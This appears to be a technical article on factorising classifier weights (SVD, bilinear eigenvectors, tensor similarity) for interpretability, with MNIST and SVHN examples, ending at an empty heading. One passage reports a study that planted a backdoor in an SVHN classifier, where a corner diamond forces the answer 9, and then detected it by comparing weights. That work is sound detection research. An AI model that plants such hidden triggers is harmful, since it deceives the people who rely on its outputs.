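# Factorising trained classifiers into low-rank or sparse parts for interpretation, and how the MNIST results compare

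## Classifiers, weight matrices and factorisations

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a small image, to one of a fixed number of classes. A classifier of handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel as a list of numbers and returns ten scores, called logits, one for each digit from 0 to 9. It chooses the digit with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts all ten logits into probabilities. Training produces the rule from pixels to logits by adjusting thousands of numbers, called weights, until the classifier gets most of a set of labelled examples right.

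Anyone with a copy of a trained classifier can inspect every weight, but a list of eighty thousand numbers explains very little. Factorising rewrites the arrays of weights, or the values they produce, as a product or sum of simpler arrays, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, and then Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did this for digit classifiers of a special design. Their components reproduce each classifier exactly, and many look like pen strokes or whole digits.

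### Three sets of images

The digits come from MNIST. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with values from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and no writer appears in both the training and the test set. The makers scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then centred it by its centre of mass. This alignment matters for interpretation because the top stroke of a 5 lands in roughly the same place each time, so a fixed pattern of pixels can serve as a template for it.

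The test set is small and researchers have used it for decades, which raises the worry that they have tuned their methods to it. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, checked. The original test set had 60,000 images, of which 50,000 were never distributed and later lost, and they reconstructed the missing ones from the source archive. A convolutional network with 0.82% errors on the official test images made 1.08% errors on the reconstructed ones. Published error rates are therefore slightly too low, though the ranking of classifiers broadly survives. An error rate near 1% on 10,000 images also carries an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points either way. (The test images are not in random order, either. LeCun and colleagues' page describes the first 5,000 as the cleaner half, but Yadav and Bottou traced those to the students and the cleaner ones to the second half.)

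Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) has the same format as MNIST, but its images are harder to classify. It contains 70,000 product photographs from the retailer Zalando, reduced to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and sorted into ten classes such as trouser, coat, sandal and bag. In the paper's benchmark, one type of small neural network correctly classifies about 97% of MNIST digits and 87% of Fashion-MNIST images.

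The Street View House Numbers dataset, SVHN, contains digits taken from photographs of buildings. Netzer, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, and it has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 easier extra digits. The images vary in font, lighting and sharpness, and the best of the early systems they tried reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with about 98% for people. Each cropped image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, according to the catalogue of the software library TensorFlow. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) uses SVHN to look for simple structure across several layers at once.

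### Weights as images, and where that stops

The simplest classifier for MNIST is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, once per class:

$$z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{784} w_{kj}\,x_j + b_k$$

Here $x_j$ is the brightness of pixel $j$, $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The weights form a matrix $W$ with ten rows and 784 columns. Each number in a row belongs to one pixel, so the row can be displayed as a 28 by 28 image, for example with positive weights in blue and negative weights in red. Apart from the bias, this image fully describes how the logit is computed. Ink on a blue pixel raises the logit, ink on a red pixel lowers it, and the effect of one pixel never depends on another.

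This picture needs careful reading because only differences between rows affect the probabilities. Adding the same image to all ten rows shifts all ten logits equally. Some pixels near the edge are background in every training image, so the training images don't affect their weights. Unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them, the picture shows their random initial values.

Linear classifiers are easy to read but not very accurate (LeCun and colleagues list one with a 12% test error), so most classifiers stack several layers. The standard design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each hidden layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of biases, and applies a nonlinear function, typically to each number separately (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025, *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*). A common choice is the rectified linear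 unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each position in a hidden layer is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. The small network in the Fashion-MNIST comparison above has 100 hidden neurons with ReLU, so its weight matrices are 100 by 784 and 10 by 100, a total of 79,400 weights before biases.

Without the ReLU, the second layer would add nothing, because the two matrices would combine into one, $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$, whose ten rows would again be ten images. With the ReLU, one can still view each of the 100 first-layer rows as an image, but it is difficult to follow those images through to a class.

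Multiplying a ReLU network's weight matrices together can hide what a logit depends on. For example, a network with two input pixels might have hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and the logit $h_1 + h_2$. This logit equals $|x_1 - x_2|$, the contrast between the pixels, but multiplying the weights as if the ReLU were absent gives $(1, -1) + (-1, 1) = (0, 0)$, a blank image. For any one input, the network does behave like a linear classifier, with weights $(1, -1)$ when the first pixel is brighter and $(-1, 1)$ when the second is. But these weights change with the input, and 100 hidden neurons allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

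The same cancellation happens in real networks. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, multiplied adjacent weight matrices of the image classifier InceptionV1, ignoring the nonlinearities. Some of its neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. The two cases cancelled in the multiplied weights, so these boundary neurons appeared to have no connection to the fine-texture neurons two layers back, although the fine-texture neurons both excite and inhibit them, depending on the context.

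Pearce and colleagues trace the difficulty to the interactions that functions like ReLU introduce, in which the effect of one input depends on combinations of any number of others. Their classifiers use bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of the input element by element, so inputs interact only in pairs.

### Outer products, rank and sparsity

Factorisation needs a little vocabulary, and a small matrix can supply most of it. Suppose a linear classifier has three classes and images of four pixels in a two-by-two grid, with these weights:

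| Class | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The same matrix is the sum of two simpler ones:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$= \begin{pmatrix}2&0&2&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\2&2&-2&-2\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

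Each term is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row of numbers, with entries $a_i b_j$. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Here the rank is two. A single outer product is not enough because all its rows are multiples of one row, and rows A and B of the table are not multiples of each other.

The classifier is easier to describe in this form. The first component measures the brightness of the left column and adds twice this value to the score for class A and the value itself to the score for class C. The second measures how much brighter the top is than the bottom, and a larger difference raises the scores for A and B and lowers the score for C. For a matrix this small, the factors contain more numbers than the matrix itself (14 against 12), but a 100 by 784 matrix of rank 5 could be stored as 4,420 numbers instead of 78,400.

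The split above is one of infinitely many exact splits. For example, replacing the first row vector with the sum of the two, $(2, 1, 0, -1)$, and the second column vector with $(-1, 2, -2)$, while keeping the other two vectors, gives the same matrix. The "left column" component is gone, and the weights alone don't determine which version is right. A method that factorises a matrix therefore has to add a condition, for instance that the parts be orthogonal or contain many zeros, and the components it finds depend partly on that condition as well as on the classifier.

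A tensor is an array with any number of indices. A vector has one, a matrix has two, and a third-order tensor has three, like a stack of matrices. The outer product of three vectors is a third-order tensor with entries $a_i b_j c_k$, and the rank of a tensor is again the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Writing a tensor as a sum of outer products is called a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) points out that a bilinear layer already has this form.

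Borsoi and colleagues explain that, unlike the terms of a matrix factorisation, the terms of a CP decomposition are unique under mild conditions, up to their order and scaling, so the freedom in the example above disappears. However, finding the decomposition is computationally hard in general, and the rank can exceed every dimension of the array. By their formula, almost every 10 by 10 by 10 array of complex numbers has rank 36, whereas a 10 by 10 matrix has rank at most 10.

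Low rank and sparsity are separate properties. A matrix of all ones has rank one but no zeros, while a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank and as few nonzero entries as full rank allows. "Sparse" has two senses. A factor has sparse entries when many of its numbers are zero, as in $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. A set of components has sparse use when only a few of them matter for any one input. In the example, the first component contributes nothing for an image with a dark left column, and this would be true even if the component had no zero entries on the class side.

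### Why look for parts other than neurons

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews why many researchers gave up interpreting networks one neuron at a time. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property known as polysemanticity. In a well-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the units of computation are patterns across many neurons, researchers need a method for finding those patterns, and factorisation is a natural candidate.

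Several 2026 papers challenged that argument. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes much of the earlier evidence to flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and to weak tools. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements that left its size and training data unchanged. Work on language models gives similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to re-describe activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, confirm that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

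Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that their sparsity figures come from one model, and measures 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment they process, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

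These studies weaken the claim that neurons are never the right parts, but none of them concerns a small MNIST perceptron, so they do not settle whether its neurons are readable. Even if neurons are readable, factorising can still describe the weights with fewer parts. Voss and colleagues found a group of six InceptionV1 neurons whose incoming weights were mostly combinations of two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse. They also note that a factor can itself mix unrelated things, and that factors no longer line up with the nonlinearity, which acts on neurons one by one. The second problem is serious in a ReLU network, because one has to convert factors back to neurons before applying the ReLU.

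### Weights, activations and the function

"Factorising a classifier" can refer to three different objects, and the two-pixel network from earlier shows that they need not agree.

Its first-layer weights are the matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The second row is minus the first, so the matrix has rank one. Factorising weights has the advantage of requiring no data, so the result does not depend on the choice of images. But a weight's size is an imperfect guide to its importance, because a weight on an MNIST pixel that is always background can be very large without ever changing the classifier's answer.

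The activation matrix contains the hidden neurons' outputs on a particular dataset, with one row per image and one column per neuron. For the images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the two-pixel network gives activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which form a matrix of rank two. For $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, it gives $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which form a matrix of rank one. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference in rank comes only from the data. Sharkey and colleagues raise this dependence on the data as a problem for sparse autoencoders and related methods. They add that these methods describe the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself.

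The third object, and the one we would most like to factorise, is the function that maps images to logits. Different weights can compute the same function. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights into a hidden neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves every logit unchanged, but generally changes a factorisation of the first matrix by size. This problem does not arise for a linear classifier, because the matrix $W$ (with its biases) is the function. A ReLU perceptron has no such matrix, so factorising its function requires first approximating it with something that has one. A bilinear layer needs no such approximation because, as Pearce and colleagues show, a single third-order tensor expresses everything the layer computes.

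## How fidelity and interpretability are measured

A factorisation helps a reader only if its components still describe the original classifier and the reader can understand them. Fidelity is how closely the factorised classifier matches the original. Researchers measure it by the error in the weights, the share of the outputs' variance that the components explain, the accuracy left after truncation (dropping the smaller components), the behaviour left after ablation (removing chosen components to see how the output changes), and whether the two classifiers give the same output for every possible input. The same factorisation can score 99% on one of these measures and 1% on another.

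### Weights, outputs and accuracy

The error in the weights is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the original matrix $W$ and its approximation $\widehat{W}$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of perpendicular rank-one parts, and keeping the $r$ largest parts gives the rank-$r$ approximation with the smallest such error.

The variance explained depends on the inputs $x$ as well as on the weights:

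$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx-\widehat{W}x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, and the ratio is a share of variance when the inputs have mean zero. *BALF* (González-Martínez, 2025) calls this ratio retained energy and uses it to decide how many components to keep in each layer of an image classifier.

Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and its two independent inputs have mean zero and variances 0.01 and 100. The best rank-one approximation keeps the 10 and drops the 1, which preserves 100/101 of the squared weights, or 99%. However, the first input hardly varies, so the first output has a variance of only $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$, while the second has a variance of $1^2 \times 100 = 100$. The approximation therefore explains only 1/101 of the output variance, about 1%.

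The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales the inputs to equal variance before the SVD. In the example, whitening multiplies the columns of $W$ by the inputs' standard deviations, 0.1 and 10. The diagonal entries become 1 and 10, so the SVD now keeps the second component. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) describes the general version, which also removes correlations between inputs. After whitening, the size of each component equals the output error from dropping it.

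Accuracy can agree with either measure. If a classifier uses these two outputs but picks its class from the sign of the first one alone, the approximation that explains 1% of the variance preserves every decision:

| Component kept | Squared weights kept | Output variance explained | Decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | all |
| 1 | 1% | 99% | none better than chance |

In real networks, output error is generally a better guide to accuracy than weight error. González-Martínez quotes results by Kalle and colleagues, who used tensor factorisation to remove a third of the parameters from ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Accuracy fell by 20.14 percentage points when they minimised the error in the weights, and by 6.90 points when they took the data into account.

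Output error at one layer is still only an indirect guide to error in the network's final outputs. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves that when a method replaces a layer's activations with a reconstruction, the error in the final outputs is at most $L$ times the error in the activations, where $L$ is an upper bound on how much the rest of the network can magnify a difference. In a network with many layers, the usual estimate of $L$ is a product over the layers and can be much too high. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) and *LSVD* (2026) instead weight errors by their estimated effect on the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

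Accuracy is a coarse measure of fidelity because two classifiers that each get 98% of digits right can disagree on up to 4% of them. Pearce and colleagues use accuracy for their MNIST truncation curves, so these curves show how well a truncated classifier works and only indirectly how closely it follows the original.

### Behaviour under ablation

An ablation test has to specify which components to remove and what to replace them with. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average value, or its value on another input (resampling).

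It matters which components are removed, because two components can cancel each other's effects on the output. Removing either one alone then changes the output, but removing both does not, so a test that only removes them together would wrongly make both look unimportant.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule can matter. It splits the weights of a small language model into rank-one components, trained so that only a few matter for any one input. The original model has a loss of 2.71 (lower is better), compared with 2.72 for the model with all components in place. Randomly weakening the components that the method rates as unimportant raises the loss to 2.84, and removing them entirely raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.72 after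 82%, so these small gaps in loss correspond to large differences in training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant components. The divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. So the components do fairly well on an average-case test but fail a severe worst-case test. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness to such searches is necessarily desirable, so it isn't obvious how severe the test should be.

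The wrong set of components can also get a good ablation score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections. They scored each circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit that agreed less often with the full model got the better score.

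The choice of replacement made a large difference in some tasks. When Geng and colleagues made their own variants of a known circuit for comparing years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under replacement by zero. Part of this gap may arise because their check on new prompts also used resampling. But they also reversed 96 of 100 selected errors by restoring some of the full model's signals, which is good evidence that the artificial signals around a circuit distort its score.

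Different ways of replacing a removed part sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model that is given sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. Removing a particular group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, under all three replacements tried.

### Equality on all inputs

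Output variance, accuracy and ablation scores all depend on a choice of test inputs. For a bilinear layer it is possible to avoid this choice, because each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

$$z_k=\sum_{i,j}A_{kij}\,x_i x_j$$

Here $A$ is the layer's third-order tensor, and different tensors can give the same function. Since $x_1x_2 = x_2x_1$, a weight of 1 at position $(1,2)$ has the same effect as a weight of 1 at $(2,1)$, or a weight of 1/2 at each. Symmetrisation removes this ambiguity by replacing both $A_{kij}$ and $A_{kji}$ with their average. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

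Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turn this into a graded measure called tensor similarity. In its simplest form, it is the cosine between two symmetrised tensors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

The inner product $\langle A,B\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and $\|A\|$ is the square root of $\langle A,A\rangle$. The similarity lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. It therefore does not detect changes of scale, such as doubling every logit, which leaves the chosen digit unchanged but makes the classifier's probabilities more extreme.

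There is a close link between this comparison of weights and a comparison of behaviour. Imagine feeding both layers random noise, with every input drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single output, $A$ and $B$ are symmetric matrices, and the average product of the two outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top A x)(x^\top B x)\big]=2\,\langle A,B\rangle+\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)$$

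where $\mathrm{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace term matters. Take the functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Their matrices have no nonzero entry in common, so the simple cosine is 0. Yet neither output is ever negative, so they agree to some extent, and including the trace term gives a similarity of 1/3.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues include the traces in what they call the Gaussian metric, and with that metric tensor similarity equals expected agreement on Gaussian inputs. The procedure they print for bilinear layers computes only the symmetrised inner product, however, and without the traces the equality is approximate. (For deep polynomial networks, a recursive version avoids building the full tensor.)

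One of their tests uses a backdoor, a hidden rule that responds to a trigger in the input. They trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on greyscale house numbers from SVHN. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The classifier answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing.

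To see whether a measure registers the change, they compared copies of the classifier saved before and after the backdoor training. The number $\Delta$ is the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods, so a larger $\Delta$ means a clearer break:

| What is compared | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
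| Weight matrices, by plain cosine | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on the altered images give the clearest signal, but comparing them requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, and looking at each digit separately points to the 9. However, it needs an earlier copy of the classifier to compare against, and it doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like. The plain cosine also detects part of the change, so tensor similarity's advantage here is moderate.

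The difference is clearer in a second SVHN experiment. The classifier first learned the digits 0 to 4, then one more digit at each stage, and then trained for a stage without the 9. During that stage, the part of the tensor responsible for the 9 resembled what it had been before the 9 was introduced, and it changed back when the 9 returned. Output similarity and plain cosine similarity between weights showed these changes much more weakly.

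Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tracked a network as it learned modular addition, and found that the function it computed kept changing after its test accuracy reached 100%. In a two-layer language model, tensor similarity showed sharp transitions during training that the other measures blurred. They didn't work out what changed in the model at those transitions.

Real images are not Gaussian noise, so agreement on noise might not predict agreement on digits. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked this with tiny networks whose task was to pick the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. On eight, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9. On the ninth, where the last number was always −10, it was 0.61. They attribute the drop to the many weights that had almost no effect on the answer.

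The same problem can arise on MNIST. Two digit classifiers could differ only in their weights on the border pixels that are always background, and tensor similarity would count that difference even though it never affects the output on a digit. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose, since counting such differences is useful when looking for a backdoor in a corner of the image.

The larger restriction is that tensor similarity applies only to networks whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, such as those with bilinear layers. This excludes ReLU classifiers.

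### Why exact factorisations still involve a trade-off

An exact factorisation adds up to the original classifier. While every component stays in place, its weights, outputs and accuracy are those of the original on all inputs. Pearce and colleagues split each logit of a bilinear classifier exactly, as follows:

$$z_k=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern that the layer compares with its input. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets the strength and sign of the pattern's contribution.

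A decomposition can be exact without being easy to interpret. Treating every weight as its own component, for example, is exact. One of the MNIST classifiers has 512 eigenvalues for each digit, so a complete account would need 5,120 pictures. The problem is much worse in deeper networks. Pearce and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of bilinear layers. A three-layer network of width 100 would have a million first-layer eigenvectors.

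Fidelity falls only when components are dropped. In a single layer, the eigenvectors for one digit are perpendicular and have length one, so dropping some of them changes that digit's logit by at most the largest dropped $|\lambda_i|$ times $\|x\|^2$, the squared length of the layer's input. If this product is 1 for each of two digits, truncation cannot reverse their order when their logits differ by more than 2. The limit holds for every input, including images that look nothing like a digit.

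The fewer components a reader keeps, the more error they must accept. An approximate method, such as fitting a polynomial to a ReLU network, loses some fidelity before any components are dropped.

### Stand-ins for interpretability

No formula measures whether a person understands a component, so researchers use indirect measures, the simplest of which is the number of components. Ten components are easier to read than a thousand if they are about equally complicated. But it can be hard to say what counts as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues counted in three different ways when they compared their components with those of another method, because one unit of the other method could affect several layers at once. The total can also be much larger than the number needed for a given input. Their model has about 10,000 active components, of which it needs about 205 for each word or word fragment.

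The number of components needed also depends on the output being explained. Pearce and colleagues used two eigenvectors to approximate each sparse autoencoder feature in a language model. The approximations' average correlation with the features' true activations was 0.17 for the autoencoders with the least training and 0.59 for those with 16 times as much. The language model's weights were the same throughout, and the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

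Even a single component can be too dense to read. Counting its nonzero entries doesn't work well, because trained weights are almost never exactly zero. A common alternative is the effective number of nonzero entries:

$$s(v)=\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2=\frac{\left(\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

For $(1,1,1,1)$ this gives 4, and for $(1,0,0,0)$ it gives 1. For $(10,1,1,1)$ it gives $169/103$, or about 1.6, because one entry dominates. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) notes that the measure lies between 1 and the length of the vector, never exceeds the number of nonzero entries, and changes little when the entries change slightly. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) places both the measure and the number of nonzero entries in a family whose members differ in how much weight they give to small entries.

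The meaning of the number depends on the vector it is computed from. Pearce and colleagues apply the formula to an eigenvector's pixels, which gives an effective pixel count, and to a digit's eigenvalues, which gives an effective number of eigenvectors. Adding noise to the training images gave sparser eigenvectors but more of them, so the two counts can move in opposite directions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies a rescaled version of the ratio to one component's activations across many inputs, which measures how sparsely the component is used. None of these numbers depends on where the large entries are, so sixty pixels in the shape of a pen stroke get the same score as the same sixty values scattered over the image.

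Stability across training runs helps rule out patterns that arose by chance. When Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers from different random starts, the top eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. But a stable pattern might reflect the data more than the classifier, since the average image of a 3 is also very stable. Components can also differ between classifiers that compute the same function, because when two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors will do equally well.

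A stricter test is to recover a known mechanism. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier to recognise images that resemble either a particular image of a 1 or its photographic negative, and found a single large eigenvalue whose eigenvector matched the target. This is a clear success, but the task suits the method because a squared term responds equally to a pattern and its opposite. A known mechanism is also likely to be simpler than whatever a network learns without one being specified, and knowing the rule behind the labels doesn't guarantee that the network follows it.

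Human judgement is the most direct measure of interpretability and the easiest to get wrong. The researchers described MNIST eigenvectors as strokes and digits from their own reading of the pictures, and they warn that an eigenvector may represent more than one thing. Appearance can also reveal little about how a pattern affects the classifier. In one experiment, they used an eigenvector that looks like a 3 to calculate a pattern that does not look like a 3 but pushes the classifier towards answering 3 when added to other images.

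That experiment is also an example of predicting an intervention's effect. Pearce and colleagues calculated the pattern from the weights, without running the classifier, and it had a much stronger effect than the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals.

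*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives formulas for scoring predictions about the effects of changing a component. One is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. This correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were ten times too large, so the average absolute difference between the two is also useful. Both measures share the problems of ablation, since the measured effect depends on what replaces the component.

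When a logit is an exact sum of eigenvector terms, even a perfect score on both measures would be little evidence of interpretability. Removing eigenvector $i$ changes the logit by exactly $\lambda_i (v_i\cdot x)^2$, whether or not anyone can make sense of $v_i$. It would be more informative to show people the eigenvectors as pictures and ask them which images will change class when one is removed.

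## Low-rank factors of weight matrices and weight tensors

Many methods for factorising weights build on the SVD or try to avoid one of its limitations. In full, it writes a matrix $W$ as

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

The input patterns $v_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the output patterns $u_i$. Each term multiplies the dot product of the input and $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$, then adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. In a linear digit classifier, $v_i$ is an image and $u_i$ is a list of ten numbers, one for each digit.

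### The best low-rank approximation

Keeping the first $r$ terms gives $W_r$, the rank-$r$ approximation with the smallest squared error in the weights, as Eckart and Young proved in 1936. That error is $\sigma_{r+1}^2+\sigma_{r+2}^2+\dots$, the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped terms.

Truncation also limits the error in the output for any single input $x$. The error is the sum of the dropped terms, $\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$. Since the $u_i$ are perpendicular, its squared length is $\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2(v_i\cdot x)^2$, and none of these singular values is larger than $\sigma_{r+1}$. Therefore

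$$\|Wx-W_rx\|\le\sigma_{r+1}\|x\|$$

The input $v_{r+1}$ reaches this limit exactly, and no other matrix $B$ of rank $r$ has a smaller worst-case error. The patterns $v_1,\dots,v_{r+1}$ span $r+1$ dimensions and $B$ has rank $r$, so $B$ must send some unit vector in their span to zero. $W$ sends the same vector to an output of length at least $\sigma_{r+1}$, so the error of $B$ on that vector is at least $\sigma_{r+1}$.

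These are strong guarantees, but they cover one matrix and treat all input directions alike, which is the weakness that whitening addresses.

The three-class classifier of four-pixel images from earlier shows what the SVD does to a matrix whose parts are already known. That matrix was the sum of a "left column" component and a "top minus bottom" component. Its singular values are about 4.95 and 3.07, with these input patterns:

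| Singular value | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| 3.07 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

The larger component is roughly "top minus bottom" and the smaller one is roughly "left column", but each contains some of the other pattern. They mix because the SVD requires both the pixel patterns and their effects on the classes to be perpendicular. The original pixel patterns were perpendicular, but their effects on the three classes, $(1,2,-1)$ and $(2,0,1)$, were not.

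### Other ways to write the same matrix

Any matrix of rank $r$ is a product $W=AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$,

$$AB=(AM)(M^{-1}B)$$

so $AM$ and $M^{-1}B$ are equally good factors. A rank-10 factorisation can be changed in this way by choosing the 100 entries of $M$ almost freely. The second way of splitting the three-class matrix earlier was one such change.

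The SVD removes nearly all of this freedom by requiring the patterns on both sides to be perpendicular. Requiring this on only one side would still allow any rotation. If the nonzero singular values all differ, the only remaining choice is whether to flip the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two components is also allowed.

Singular vectors are also unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. For example, the matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the two axes, but adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries rotates them by 22.5 degrees. A little more training could have a similar effect on a real classifier, so individual singular vectors with close singular values are unreliable, even when the space they span together is stable.

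### Whether perpendicular parts should mean anything

Orthogonality makes the factorisation unique, but that alone is no reason to expect interpretable factors, because the patterns people use to describe digits overlap. For example, a 7 and a 1 both have a long downward stroke, so templates for them would not be orthogonal.

Suppose a linear digit classifier has ten templates of length one, and the dot product of any two is 0.3 because all digits have ink near the middle. The SVD's first input pattern is then the average of the ten templates, rescaled to length one, with $\sigma_1^2=1+9\times0.3=3.7$. Its output pattern gives the same value to all ten digits, so this component, the largest by far, raises or lowers all ten logits together and never affects which digit the classifier predicts. The best rank-one approximation keeps only this component, so it retains 37% of the sum of squared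 weights but cannot tell digits apart. The other nine squared singular values all equal 0.7, so any rotation of those nine components is an equally valid SVD. None of the ten templates, which a person could have read, appears among the SVD's input patterns.

Some results suggest that singular vectors could be interpretable. Pearce and colleagues cite work by Saxe and others on deep linear networks, where the SVD almost fully describes how the network learns a hierarchy of concepts. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) cite a result that, in ReLU layers, only inputs closely aligned with the largest singular vectors pass through the ReLU. But they also cite evidence that directions close to single neurons are more meaningful than randomly rotated ones, which fits the problem noted earlier, that factors don't line up with the ReLU. One therefore has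 to inspect the singular vectors of trained networks to find out whether they are interpretable.

### Singular vectors of trained networks

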